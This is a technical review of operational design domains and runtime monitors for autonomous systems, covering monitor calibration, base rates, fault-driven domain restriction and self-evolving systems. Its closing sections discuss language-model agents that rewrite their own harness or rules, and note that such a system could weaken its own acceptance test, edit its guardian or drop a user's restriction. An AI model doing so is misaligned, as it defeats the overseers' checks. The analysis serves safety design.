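How unusual an input is does not reliably predict whether a network will fail on it, so some monitors examine how the network responds. The simplest raises an alarm when the network's confidence score falls below a threshold. Others compare the answers of several networks, or check whether the detected runway jumps or disappears between images.

Dario and colleagues use a box monitor. They record the network's internal values when it correctly detects a training runway, sort these records into groups, and store the lowest and highest value for each group. If one value ranged from 2.0 to 5.0 in correct detections, a new detection with a value of 6.1 would trigger an alarm. They classify such methods as error monitors because an unusual internal value may come from either a strange image or a misreading of an ordinary one. Many other researchers describe these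 methods as comparisons with the training data.

This approach comes closest to measuring competence, but it fails when the network is confidently wrong. A mistaken detection can fall inside the box, and networks trained on the same images can give the same wrong answer.

An uncertainty estimate can also determine whether a function is available. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation called RAIM, in which a receiver checks whether its redundant satellite measurements agree. The landing system can then become unavailable when its estimates are too uncertain, even if nobody has identified the condition that caused the uncertainty.

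More training does not remove every kind of uncertainty. Bensalem and colleagues separate errors that a better network could avoid from errors that remain because the correct answer is unclear, as when two people would label the same image differently. If most alarms come from ambiguous images, more training may do little to enlarge the domain, and a better camera might help more.

### When a human description doesn't fit the network

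In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid object that an ODD describes the world in human terms, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers. Fog may not be as hard for the network as it is for people, and the network may fail where people see no difficulty. In one of their examples, an image network labelled street art on a building as a bus. The weather, light and road type could all have been within a typical ODD.

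They expect a more detailed ODD to close only some of these gaps. Instead, they propose testing the network to find the domain in which it actually works, then building monitors for that domain. They are unsure how feasible this is. The network's numerical limits must still be translated into conditions that engineers can use. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes writing formal requirements in terms of a network's learned representations as a challenge that is still open.

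*Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022), a doctoral thesis from the University of Waterloo, shows how much a network's difficulties can differ from a person's. It compares two driving systems in simulation. One turned camera images and a route command directly into driving actions. The other first estimated quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, then used explicit rules to control the car. Both were trained on images from two simulated towns at clear noon, clear sunset and wet noon.

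Sun tested both in another town. The 27 conditions combined cloud, rain or fog at three strengths with noon, sunset or night, and each system drove each task 100 times per condition. A system violated the requirement if the car left its lane. The system with explicit rules also had to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead accurately enough. These are the violation rates for following a lane at sunset:

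| Condition | Direct system: light / medium / heavy | System with explicit rules: light / medium / heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 14% / 26% / 30% | 0% / 0% / 1% |
| Rain | 10% / 20% / 49% | 0% / 3% / 9% |
| Fog | 18% / 24% / 50% | 0% / 9% / 18% |

The direct system performed worse in medium cloud than in medium rain or fog, though a human driver would hardly notice the cloud. According to Sun, the changing background may have interfered with the network's use of the features it needed. The other system performed well in cloud, so a weather-based ODD would need different limits for each system, even though both use a camera.

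Sun then accepted a condition into the domain only if the violation rate was below 5%. For the system with explicit rules, the average error in the distance to the vehicle ahead also had to be under 0.2 m. The direct system qualified in none of the 27 conditions. The system with explicit rules qualified in 12 for following a lane and 9 for turning at a junction. By the thesis's figures, turning in light fog at sunset also meets both limits, but Sun's list leaves it out. Neither system qualified in any night condition. Under light cloud at night, the system with explicit rules finished every run and violated the requirement in only 1% of them, but its distance error was 0.24 m.

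These limits come from measured competence, so they are a better basis for a monitor than an engineer's guess. But with only 100 runs, a condition with a true violation rate of 8% would still pass about one time in eleven. The limits also cover only weather and light conditions, so a monitor that uses them would still miss the street art.

Training data can differ from the human description too. When Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images for the runway detector, only 64% were inside the ODD. They removed the others because the input monitor would otherwise have treated approaches outside the ODD as normal.

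### A takeoff example from aviation

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe such gaps more precisely by sorting data into categories. Their example is a component that works during takeoff. It consists of a learned model and some surrounding software, and its ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There is too little data from below sea level to train the model there, so the model's own ODD starts at 0 feet. For the model, the categories are:

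| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, and this can happen | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, but this can't happen | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
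| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Data that appear to be inside because of an error | The same point, recorded as 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Data that are inside only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

How an input is classified depends on which part of the system receives it. A takeoff at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component. The surrounding software therefore has to keep this input from the model and switch to another method while the component keeps working.

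A monitor that compares speed and altitude with the ODD easily detects outliers. It misses an inlier, such as a false altimeter reading of 2,000 feet, because that is a normal altitude. Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking against an independent input. For example, a second altimeter that reads 20,000 feet would expose the error.

Novelty is harder to detect. A Mach number is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound, which is higher in warm air. In one example, the model responds to Mach 0.3 as if it were Mach 0.225 because the ODD does not include temperature. The numbers are illustrative, since warm air alone would not cause such a large difference. The aircraft is inside its ODD but outside its competence region. Kaakai and colleagues argue that if a monitor could detect such data during operation, engineers would already have added the missing parameter to the ODD.

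That argument is strongest when the monitor receives only the listed parameters, as it does here. A camera image contains much more information, so an input monitor might react to a condition that nobody had named. Sometimes a monitor can detect the effect of a condition without detecting the condition itself, for example when the model's output goes outside its permitted range.

An alarm can also mean that the ODD is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the ODD should have covered them but its limit is Mach 0.4, the monitor will keep raising alarms in normal operation until somebody corrects the limit to, say, Mach 0.5. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want engineers to analyse outliers from service rather than just filter them out.

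### Combining the ODD with uncertainty

A simple limit on visibility doesn't distinguish between fog in an empty car park, which may be harmless, and fog near pedestrians, which may be dangerous. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) combine such conditions with uncertainty about the network in an automated valet parking system.

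A fault tree starts with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and traces it back to its causes. At an AND gate, all the causes below have to occur, and at an OR gate one is enough. The lowest causes point to measurable conditions such as fog, lighting and speed, which become ODD attributes.

The researchers then turn the tree into a Bayesian network, a graph that gives the probability of each event given its causes. They add three kinds of evidence about the image network: how well its training data cover the relevant situations, how uncertain its answers are, and how thorough its testing was. They estimate uncertainty by running the image network several times while randomly switching off parts of it, and measuring how much the answers vary. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulations can refine them. During operation, the car enters the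 current conditions into the Bayesian network and calculates an updated confidence score.

An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose the detector can miss a pedestrian because of poor visibility, with a probability of 1% in clear weather, or because of a fault in its network, with a probability of 2%. If the causes are independent, the OR gate gives

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)(1 - 0.02) \approx 3.0\%$$

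If the car's sensors detect fog and the first probability rises to 20%, the result becomes 21.6%. A collision also requires a pedestrian in the car's path. If the probability of that is 5%, the AND gate gives a collision risk of 0.15% in clear weather and 1.1% in fog. The monitor can base its alarm on this risk, so it doesn't need a fixed limit on fog.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the method in a driving simulator, where the score changed with weather, road type and speed. They did not measure whether low scores predicted missed pedestrians or compare the method with a simpler monitor. They also measured data coverage crudely, as the share of samples that show relevant situations, so thousands of nearly identical foggy images would score well.

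The method can also refine ODD limits automatically by learning rules from simulations. Somebody should check these rules, because the paper's examples, as printed, can conflict. A car at 60 km/h in dry weather can satisfy one rule that puts it outside the ODD and another that puts it inside.

Sun's thesis also uses a Bayesian network, but with a detailed map and failure rates from earlier tests. The car compares the lane markings and landmarks it detects with those on the map. If they disagree, the network calculates how likely it is that the car has left its ODD. Sun tested this in simulation and on recordings from a shuttle bus, some with artificial fog, rain or snow. According to the thesis abstract, using knowledge from earlier tests makes safety warnings more accurate.

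Geofencing, the main alternative to the map comparison, checks only whether the car is in an approved area, so it wouldn't detect slush covering the lane markings on an approved road. The map comparison could, but the mismatch alone isn't enough to tell whether the car's perception or the map is wrong. After roadworks, the car may detect the new lanes correctly and still trigger an alarm because the map is out of date.

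In the same thesis, Sun tried to enlarge the domain by training image networks on artificially altered pictures of conditions in which they had performed badly. This made the networks more robust, especially against strong disturbances. The old failure rates no longer apply to the retrained networks, so engineers have to measure new ones before a monitor can use them.

### Why most alarms can be false

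Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if the system rarely leaves its domain. Suppose a system is outside 0.1% of the time. Its monitor detects 95% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 8.7\%$$

In a million checks, the system is outside its domain in 1,000, and the monitor catches 950 of these. But it also raises 9,990 false alarms in the other 999,000 checks, or about one every ten seconds at ten checks a second. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

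Laboratory tests can hide this problem. If half the test inputs come from outside the domain, 99% of the same monitor's alarms are correct.

Combining monitors can help, depending on the rule. The table assumes two such monitors that make their errors independently:

| Rule for an alarm | Cases caught out of 1,000 | False alarms per million checks | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
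| Either of two monitors | 998 | 19,880 | 5% |
| Both monitors | 903 | 100 | 90% |

The "either" rule reduces missed exits from 50 to about 2 but doubles the false alarms, while the "both" rule removes almost all false alarms but nearly doubles the missed exits. Dario and colleagues connect their three monitors in series, and any one of them can reject an image, so their design follows the "either" rule. This makes sense if the monitors detect different problems, because requiring agreement would miss the problems that only one of them can detect.

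The "both" rule also depends on the two monitors making independent errors. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain, and only 15% of alarms would be correct.

The system could also require an alarm to persist. If it checks ten times a second, it might react only when eight of the last ten checks raised an alarm. If errors are independent, this rule would detect 98.9% of exits that last the full second and produce almost no false alarms. However, the system would take at least 0.8 seconds to react, during which a car at 111 km/h travels 25 m. It would also miss shorter exits.

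Ryan and McDermid ask whether brief exits, even fairly frequent ones, might be tolerable. The answer depends on the hazard. An aircraft that exceeds its permitted descent angle for a tenth of a second may be in no danger, while failing to detect a nearby pedestrian for 0.8 seconds could be fatal. Persistence also helps less in practice than in this calculation, because consecutive errors are rarely independent. For example, a wet lens can cause false alarms for minutes.

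Dario and colleagues measure how many dangerous images a monitor rejects, how many it lets through and how many safe ones it rejects unnecessarily. An image counts as dangerous if the network misses the runway or detects one in the wrong place, whether or not the image is inside the ODD. Rejecting a strange image that the network would have handled correctly therefore counts as an unnecessary rejection.

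### Keeping the monitor independent

A monitor is most useful when it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the system. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and its monitor normally misses 5% of them. If the misses are independent of the cause of the error, 5 errors go undetected. But if 20 of the errors come from a dirty lens and the monitor uses the same camera, it may miss all 20, plus 5% of the other 80, for a total of 24.

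A landing-cone monitor can still check the aircraft's position when the runway camera is dirty, because it uses GPS and motion sensors. Those sensors can't detect the dirt, so another check has to. Separate training data and development teams can also reduce shared mistakes. The CORAL sorting robot had no such separation, because the same classifier sorted the objects and determined when to ask for help.

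A box monitor needs the network's internal values, so it can't be fully independent of the network. An independent monitor of images may need another neural network, since Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative for complex vision tasks. That second network needs its own tests and can fail too. A practical compromise is to let the monitor read the system's internal values but prevent the learning process from changing the monitor.

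### Recalibrating a monitor after an update

An update can invalidate an error monitor even if it improves the system. In the earlier box example, correct detections produced values from 2.0 to 5.0. If an update shifted that range to 3.5–7.0, the old monitor would raise false alarms for correct detections above 5.0. It would also accept values between 2.0 and 3.5, which the new network might produce only when it is wrong. Confidence thresholds have the same problem. Dario and colleagues calculated a threshold of 0.695 for their runway detector, and another version of the detector would need its own.

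An input monitor avoids this problem because it doesn't use the network's internal values. But it can't detect forgetting. If an update makes a car's network worse in rain, the old rain images remain in the training data, so the monitor still accepts rain.

Engineers therefore have to repeat the monitor's tests as well as the system's. If the monitor raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary inputs, a test with 1,000 of them would produce about ten false alarms, and the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Measuring the share of exits caught is harder because it requires examples from outside the domain. If those make up 0.1% of operation, collecting 1,000 takes about a million checks. A company that releases updates in batches can build a test set in advance and reuse it, but a system that learns after every example would have to pause its learning for these tests or limit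 its updates so that the old calibration still applies.

Ryan and McDermid recommend keeping changes to the real domain as small as possible during an update. If that domain changes substantially, the safety measures around the network may also need to be redesigned.

A monitor that learns can adapt to such changes, but it may also treat a gradual decline as normal. Suppose a monitor keeps a running average of image brightness. With each new image, it moves the average 1% of the way towards the new value, and it raises an alarm if the image's brightness differs from the average by more than 10 units. A sudden drop of 50 units triggers an alarm. But if a lens gets dirty and brightness falls by 0.05 units per image, the average lags by about 5 units. After 1,000 images, brightness has also dropped by 50 units, without an alarm. A fixed reference would have triggered one after about 200 images.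 Developers can use the moving average to detect sudden changes and a fixed reference to detect slow ones.

### Monitoring a team

A monitor on one machine may have no information about the condition that puts the whole team outside its domain. Suppose five cars share two remote drivers, and each car may enter a difficult junction only if a remote driver is available. Three cars check at the same moment, and each finds a driver available. If all three enter difficult junctions, one will have no driver, even though every monitor applied its rule correctly. A shared monitor could prevent this by reserving a driver for each car before it enters.

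A team monitor would have to follow the customer's record between the database and email agents to catch the leak described in the previous section. It needs current information from every member, which it may lose when a link fails. It can also receive wrong information, such as an outdated range from a roadside sensor. Kaakai and colleagues mainly consider single models and leave systems of several interacting models to future work.

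Simply collecting the local alarms creates another base-rate problem. If each of 20 agents independently raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, at least one does so in about 18% of checks. A team that stopped at every alarm would often stop unnecessarily, but one that waited for several alarms could miss a problem that only one agent can detect.

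## How a running system restricts or extends its own domain

When a domain monitor raises an alarm, changing the domain is sometimes better than stopping the system. A car with weak brakes may still be able to drive slowly, so it can restrict its domain to the conditions it can handle. A sensor network that delivers too little data may only need a better radio, so it could extend its domain by adding one. In both cases the domain changes during operation, when engineers may have no chance to test the result.

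### Redrawing the ODD after a fault

A written ODD normally assumes that every part of the vehicle works. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposes keeping a version of the ODD in the car's software and changing it whenever the car's capabilities change. If a sensor fault cuts the detection range from 150 m to 60 m, the highest safe speed falls from 111 to 66 km/h by the braking formula for the car in fog, so the car could continue on slower roads.

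Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe how the parts of this design work together:

1. Health monitors check the state of the system.
2. A manager works out from their reports which restrictions the ODD now needs.
3. A domain monitor checks whether the car is operating within the restricted domain.
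4. A supervisor selects the operating mode, such as normal driving or an emergency manoeuvre.

The design links the ODD to the system's functional requirements so that the manager can determine which conditions depend on which parts. Colwell built a proof of concept but did not settle how the driving software should use the restrictions.

Nolte and colleagues consider that link essential. A car whose left-hand radar has failed could stop changing lanes to the left, which is much less drastic than an emergency manoeuvre. But such tactical decisions can take seconds, so the car may also need a separate fallback that reacts faster to critical errors.

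Sometimes a vehicle can compensate for a fault without restricting its domain. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) describes adaptation at two levels. When an actuator weakens, the motion controller can adjust, for instance by steering more with the other wheels. The driving system as a whole can also plan manoeuvres that the controller can still carry out. The domain has to shrink only if the controller cannot fully compensate for the loss.

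How much ability a damaged car needs also depends on what it has to do next. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes faults after which the vehicle should continue in a degraded mode from those after which it only has to reach a safe stop. Crossing one lane to the hard shoulder takes less ability than finishing a 20 km trip.

### A car with weakened brakes

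*Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, 2024), a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, gives a numerical example of a domain restriction. It separates the system's capability, which the developer determines, from the ODD, which a third party controls. The capability corresponds to the competence region.

In their example, the ODD contains situations that need up to 2 kN of braking force, and the intact car can supply 3 kN. (The forces are illustrative, since 3 kN would slow a 1,500 kg car by only 2 m/s².)

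| Braking force available | Force the permitted situations may need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kN | Up to 2 kN | Full ODD |
| 2.3 kN | Up to 2 kN | Full ODD, with less in reserve |
| 1.5 kN | Up to 0.98 kN | Restricted domain |

Mut and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the car's ability to keep its whole ODD after losing some braking force. At 1.5 kN the ODD no longer fits within the car's capability, so the system has to find a smaller set of situations that does. It can do this by lowering the maximum speed or keeping a longer distance from other vehicles. If it finds no safe set, it may have to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

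The braking distance at speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ is

$$s = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Deceleration is proportional to braking force. If the usable force falls from 2 to 0.98 kN, a car that keeps its speed needs about twice the distance to brake. To keep the distance the same, it has to slow to 70% of its speed, for example from 120 to 84 km/h. Mut and colleagues instead reduce speed in proportion to the loss of force, which would mean slowing to 59 km/h, more than is needed to keep the braking distance the same.

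The 0.98 kN figure is unexplained, but it is close to two-thirds of 1.5 kN, the same proportion as 2 to 3 in the intact car. Applying that proportion to 2.3 kN would limit the car to about 1.5 kN, yet the example leaves the ODD unchanged. That leaves a reserve of only 0.3 kN, so if the true braking force were 14% below the measured force, the car could no longer handle everything in its ODD. The car's resilience therefore depends on how accurately it can measure its braking force.

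The researchers demonstrated the lower speed in a traffic simulator, with limits of 5 and 2 m/s. The vehicle did not collide with anything in either run, but it reached its goal in only one. So few runs cannot establish that the restricted domain is safe, but they illustrate that a restriction can avoid a collision and still prevent the vehicle from completing its task.

### The moment of change

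Moving from one domain to another may be unsafe even if both domains are safe. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* uses the example of one car following another on a motorway. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, so 50 m at 100 km/h. If it starts to rain, that distance may suddenly be too short, although neither car has done anything different.

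An invented calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose the rear car needs one second to react. If $v$ and $b$ are its speed and braking, and $v_f$ and $b_f$ are those of the car in front, the safe distance is

$$d = v + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

For a dry road, the developer might assume that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². At 100 km/h, the safe distance is then 44 m, so a gap of 50 m is enough. In rain, with assumed braking rates of 4 and 6 m/s², the safe distance rises to 60 m, and the same gap is 10 m too short.

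The rear car can fix this by slowing to about 95 km/h, which takes just over a second of gentle braking. During that time, it could hit the car in front if that car braked as hard as possible. Fraunhofer therefore derives two thresholds, one for the braking capacity the car needs at the moment of change and one for the time it may take to become safe again. If the car can't meet them, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

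### When stopping is more dangerous than driving on

A minimal risk manoeuvre reduces the domain to almost nothing, since the car stops driving, but it can leave the car stationary in a lane where others are driving at full speed. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, write that stopping in a traffic lane on a motorway is usually not considered safe. A "minimal risk condition" is only the least risky state available, so the remaining risk may still be unacceptable.

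Mut and colleagues use this to argue for restricted domains, because a car that can keep driving doesn't have to stop in an unknown or dangerous place. The braking example supports them. Surrounding traffic moving at 120 km/h approaches a stopped car at 120 km/h, but it approaches a car moving at 84 km/h at only 36 km/h. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed difference, so hitting the moving car would involve less than a tenth of the energy. The car with weak brakes would also reach an exit 5 km away in under four minutes. However, this comparison assumes that the brakes don't get worse on the way.

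Kröger and Brettin listed nearly 30 reasons a car might stop in a minimal risk manoeuvre, then traced what could follow from five of them. After the stop, a remote operator can decide to leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or move it slowly to a better place. Moving it can make matters worse, because the operator's connection might fail halfway, a damaged car might swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers might not expect a stationary car to start moving.

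European rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after checks confirm that the cause is gone, but they give the operator no detailed procedure for a car whose fault persists. Kröger and Brettin's analysis comes from brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so it can identify possible problems but can't show how often they occur.

They suggest that the ODD should perhaps exclude places where the car could not stop with an acceptable level of risk, even if it can drive there well. A long stretch of motorway without a hard shoulder might then be outside the ODD.

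*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to remote driving. Suppose an automated car reaches roadworks outside its ODD and a remote driver takes over. If the connection fails, the remote driver can't stop the car safely, and the automated system may not be able to either, because it wasn't designed for those roadworks. In an earlier simulation of an urban road with another vehicle behind, some of the same researchers judged that simply braking in a straight line was unsafe under their assumptions.

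They propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system on board can still bring the car to an adequate stop. Let $D_a$ and $D_r$ be the conditions that the automated system and the remote driver can handle, and $F$ those in which the fallback works. The domain of the pair is then

$$(D_a \cup D_r) \cap F$$

A remote driver extends the domain only as far as the fallback allows. After a failure, Colwell's car determines its domain from the parts that still work. Brettin and colleagues limit the domain beforehand, so that the vehicle never enters a place where a lost connection would leave it without a fallback.

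### From switching settings to self-evolution

The sensor network of Weyns and Andersson is a self-adaptive system. A control program chooses the lowest radio power that is enough for the current interference and demand:

| Packets needed per second | Interference | Power setting | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 dB | Minimum | 5–8 years |
| 20 | −5 dB | Medium | 3–5 years |
| 15 | −20 dB | Maximum | 1–3 years |
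| 5 | −20 dB | Medium | 3–5 years |

The network's domain stays the same throughout, because the designers anticipated all these situations. But the network can deliver at most 30 packets per second, so if the operator wants 40, no power setting is enough.

Normally, engineers would now develop a new version. Weyns and Andersson expect this to become unmanageable as systems grow more complex, so they propose self-evolution, in which the running system extends itself:

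1. The system detects something outside its original design, or a person gives it a new goal.
2. If it has left its domain, it goes to a safe state.
3. It obtains an evolution target, which specifies the conditions that the extended system has to cover and how well it must perform in them.
4. It searches a "computing warehouse", a catalogue of software components. Each component has a data sheet describing what it can do and a guide to installing it.
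5. It tries candidate designs in a sandbox, a test environment separate from the running system, until one meets the target.
6. It installs the new configuration.

People can watch the process on a dashboard, add goals or constraints, comment on what the system has detected and advise on the new design.

In the example, the operator sets a target of 20 to 40 packets per second between 0 and −20 dB. The network finds a module that can switch between two radio frequencies. According to its data sheet, the module supports up to 50 packets per second and interference down to −30 dB. The network checks that the module is compatible with its devices, tests it in the sandbox and installs it.

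Weyns and Andersson have not built this system, and they call the architecture "explorative, even in parts, speculative". The warehouse does not exist yet, and they list searching for suitable components, detecting novelty and designing the data sheets among the open problems. The control program also has to change in step with the network it controls. In the example, the operator supplies the new goal, so the network doesn't have to detect that something is missing, which is one of the hardest problems.

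### What the extension adds and what it might remove

Weyns and Andersson describe the extended domain as the union of the original one and the target:

$$ODD_{\text{new}} = ODD_{\text{old}} \cup ODD_{\text{target}}$$

They define the target as conditions the original domain does not cover, but in their example the two overlap. The old network could already deliver 20 to 30 packets between 0 and −10 dB. If its maximum falls in a straight line from 30 packets at −10 dB to 10 packets at −30 dB, it could also deliver 20 packets at −20 dB. On a chart of throughput against interference, the old domain would then cover 37.5% of the target's area.

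The new maximum looks like this:

| Interference | Old maximum | New maximum according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to −10 dB | 30 | 40 |
| −20 dB | 20 | 40 |
| −21 dB | 19 | 19 |
| −30 dB | 10 | 10 |

At −20 dB the maximum drops from 40 packets to about 20. The drop marks the limit of what the sandbox had to test. The radio's own performance probably doesn't drop this sharply, since its data sheet specifies a higher maximum. Interference that hovers around −20 dB would repeatedly move a network with a demand of 40 packets in and out of its domain.

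The formula also assumes that the extension removes nothing, although Weyns and Andersson acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that evolution can remove parts of a domain. If the new module used 30% more energy, for example, a battery life of one to three years at maximum power would shrink to 0.8 to 2.3 years. If the operator requires batteries to last at least a year, the network could lose some of the high-interference conditions it used to handle. The calculation has to subtract whatever the update made worse, as with continual learning.

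The union is correct if the old configuration remains available and unchanged. The network could then return to its old radio settings whenever the new ones offered no advantage. But the two configurations share batteries and memory, so engineers would have to check that merely having the new module installed doesn't affect the old settings.

### Different evidence for restriction and extension

A restriction keeps the system in conditions that testers have already examined, but they examined them with an intact system. Those tests don't establish that a car is safe when a fault has left it with 1.5 kN of braking force. Its developers need evidence that it can detect the fault correctly, that the impaired car is safe in the remaining conditions, and that it can reach those conditions from wherever it is.

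Developers can prepare much of this in advance. They can limit a test car's brakes to 1.5 kN, measure how it performs and store the permitted speeds. Brettin and colleagues describe a related idea, micro-ODDs, which are small parts of the ODD with their own driving behaviour, such as slower, more careful driving on ice. But developers can't test every combination of faults. If each of ten parts can be intact, impaired or broken, there are 59,049 combinations. For most of them, the car has to rely on cautious general rules.

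An extension requires new data because nobody has tested the system in the added conditions. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. They must also repeat the old tests in case the extension made something worse, and recalibrate the domain monitor. A car can't do all this in the few seconds before it reaches a snowstorm, which is why Weyns and Andersson's system goes to a safe state before it starts searching. A sandbox can generate thousands of attempts quickly, but its results are only as reliable as its simulation of conditions that the system has never encountered.

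Wrongly restricting the domain is also usually less dangerous than wrongly extending it. A car that restricts itself because of a false brake warning usually just arrives late, but one that wrongly adds snow-covered roads to its domain may crash. This is a good reason to let a system restrict itself quickly on weak evidence, provided that it can still reach a safe place. A false alarm that makes the car stop in a motorway lane can be as dangerous as the real fault would be.

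Lifting a restriction also extends the domain, but only back to the one that testers approved for the intact car. The main task is to confirm that the fault has gone, which can be difficult if it is intermittent, such as a loose cable that works while the car is stationary. Kröger and Brettin note that even when the cause was outside the car, such as heavy rain that has now stopped, rejoining fast traffic from the hard shoulder can be riskier than staying there.

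### A small test of changing the rules

The sandbox in Weyns and Andersson's design needs a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory of the bank Grupo Santander, tested whether a group of language models could change such a rule themselves.

Six decision modules, three using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three using GPT-4, judged six proposals for Byzantine consensus, a type of procedure that lets a group of computers agree even if some of them send false messages. Each module had its own priority, such as sound proofs, simplicity or low cost. The proposals also had to meet fixed requirements, such as working as long as fewer than a third of the computers were faulty and being explained in at most 500 words.

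With the same judgements, the number of accepted proposals depended entirely on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| Any module can veto a proposal | 0 |
| The average score must be at least 0.6 | 6 |
| A rule that the modules designed together | 2 |
| The same rule after one change | 3 |

The modules designed their rule after the vetoes had blocked every proposal. The rule rejects a proposal if another scores at least as well with every module and better with at least one, or if any module scores it too far below its own top-scoring proposal. Each remaining proposal needs enough support within a limited number of rounds, and every concrete technical objection must be resolved.

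The modules then proposed new values for some of the numerical limits. The change needed approval from at least four modules and an external check that the fixed requirements still held. Five approved it, and the group kept the old version in case it had to revert.

The experiment shows that a group of language models can propose, check and adopt a limited change to its own rules, and leave a record for people to review. It doesn't show that the new rule is better. All six proposals met the fixed requirements before the modules judged them, so the test included no clearly unacceptable proposal that a looser rule might have accepted. Simple averaging accepted the most proposals, all six, but the number accepted doesn't measure a rule's quality.

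The reported 50% increase is also a difference of one proposal in one run, and de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz do not claim it is statistically significant. A more informative test would mix sound and flawed proposals and count how many of each the old and new rules accept.

### Who sets the acceptance test

A system that can choose its own acceptance test can pass by making the test easier. In Weyns and Andersson's design, people specify the target when they add a new goal, but when the system itself detects a new component, it takes the target from that component's data sheet. The component's supplier then effectively determines what the system tests. If the data sheet leaves out battery life, the system may never test it in the sandbox.

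*EXO* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a working runtime for language-model agents that separates proposing a change from activating it. An agent can rewrite its own harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, provides its tools and manages its memory. The model's parameters stay the same. A separate program, the guardian, tests each new version of the harness. If the new version passes, it takes effect. If it fails, the current one keeps running.

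Operators can configure Exo so that the agent can't edit the guardian or delete the record of what it has done. Exo's development configuration doesn't enforce these protections.

Self-editing saved money on repetitive work. On AppWorld, a test that uses everyday applications, the agent practised on 50 tasks and then attempted 100 new variants of them. It cost $0.141 per task, compared with $0.359 for the same agent without self-editing. Both versions passed 96.9% of the tasks, so the edits made the agent cheaper without measurably extending what it could do. In a computer game, the self-editing agent completed long combat training for about half the cost of its competitors. But it spent more than its competitors on quests, which offered few chances to reuse its new tools.

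By default, the guardian tests only whether the new code compiles into a working program. Krentsel and colleagues stress that acceptance establishes only the properties the guardian has checked. During the combat run, the agent edited its harness to keep only four earlier turn summaries in the model's input and store older strategy in a separate memory. This worked well in a game, but in an office task the same edit might drop a user's instruction not to issue payments, and the code would still compile. A better guardian would also run the new version on a fixed set of tasks, including some with such restrictions.

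Exo can restore earlier code and files, but that doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime, such as sending an email. The test before activation therefore matters most for agents whose actions are hard to reverse.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) provides a vocabulary for deciding how much a system should be allowed to change. It distinguishes who carries out a decision from who may revise how it is made. Self-tuning systems adjust parameters within a fixed program. Self-rewriting systems replace the program but keep its overall design, and self-architecting systems change the design too.

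In the sensor network, switching power levels is self-tuning, and replacing the radio software behind the same interface is self-rewriting. At every level of self-modification, the human operator decides that the network needs 40 packets per second. Tan would allow an AI to rewrite a program only if humans control its purpose and the conditions it must never violate. Tan would also require every new version to pass verification and the system to keep a tested fallback that doesn't use AI.

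A fallback helps only if the system can still switch to it. If a faulty radio update cuts the sensors off from the gateway, the gateway can't send them a command to reinstall the old version. Each sensor would need to revert on its own, for example after an hour without contact. Tan similarly argues that, in software generally, a fallback limits the damage only if switching is reversible and the new version hasn't corrupted data the old one needs.

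A self-architecting system can also make its old tests inapplicable by changing its design. If the sensors switch from packets to a daily summary, a test that counts packets per second no longer makes sense. The system would need a new test, and if it wrote that test itself, nobody independent would have checked it. Tan therefore wants any new verification procedure to be simple enough for a person to audit, even though this limits how complicated the redesign can be.

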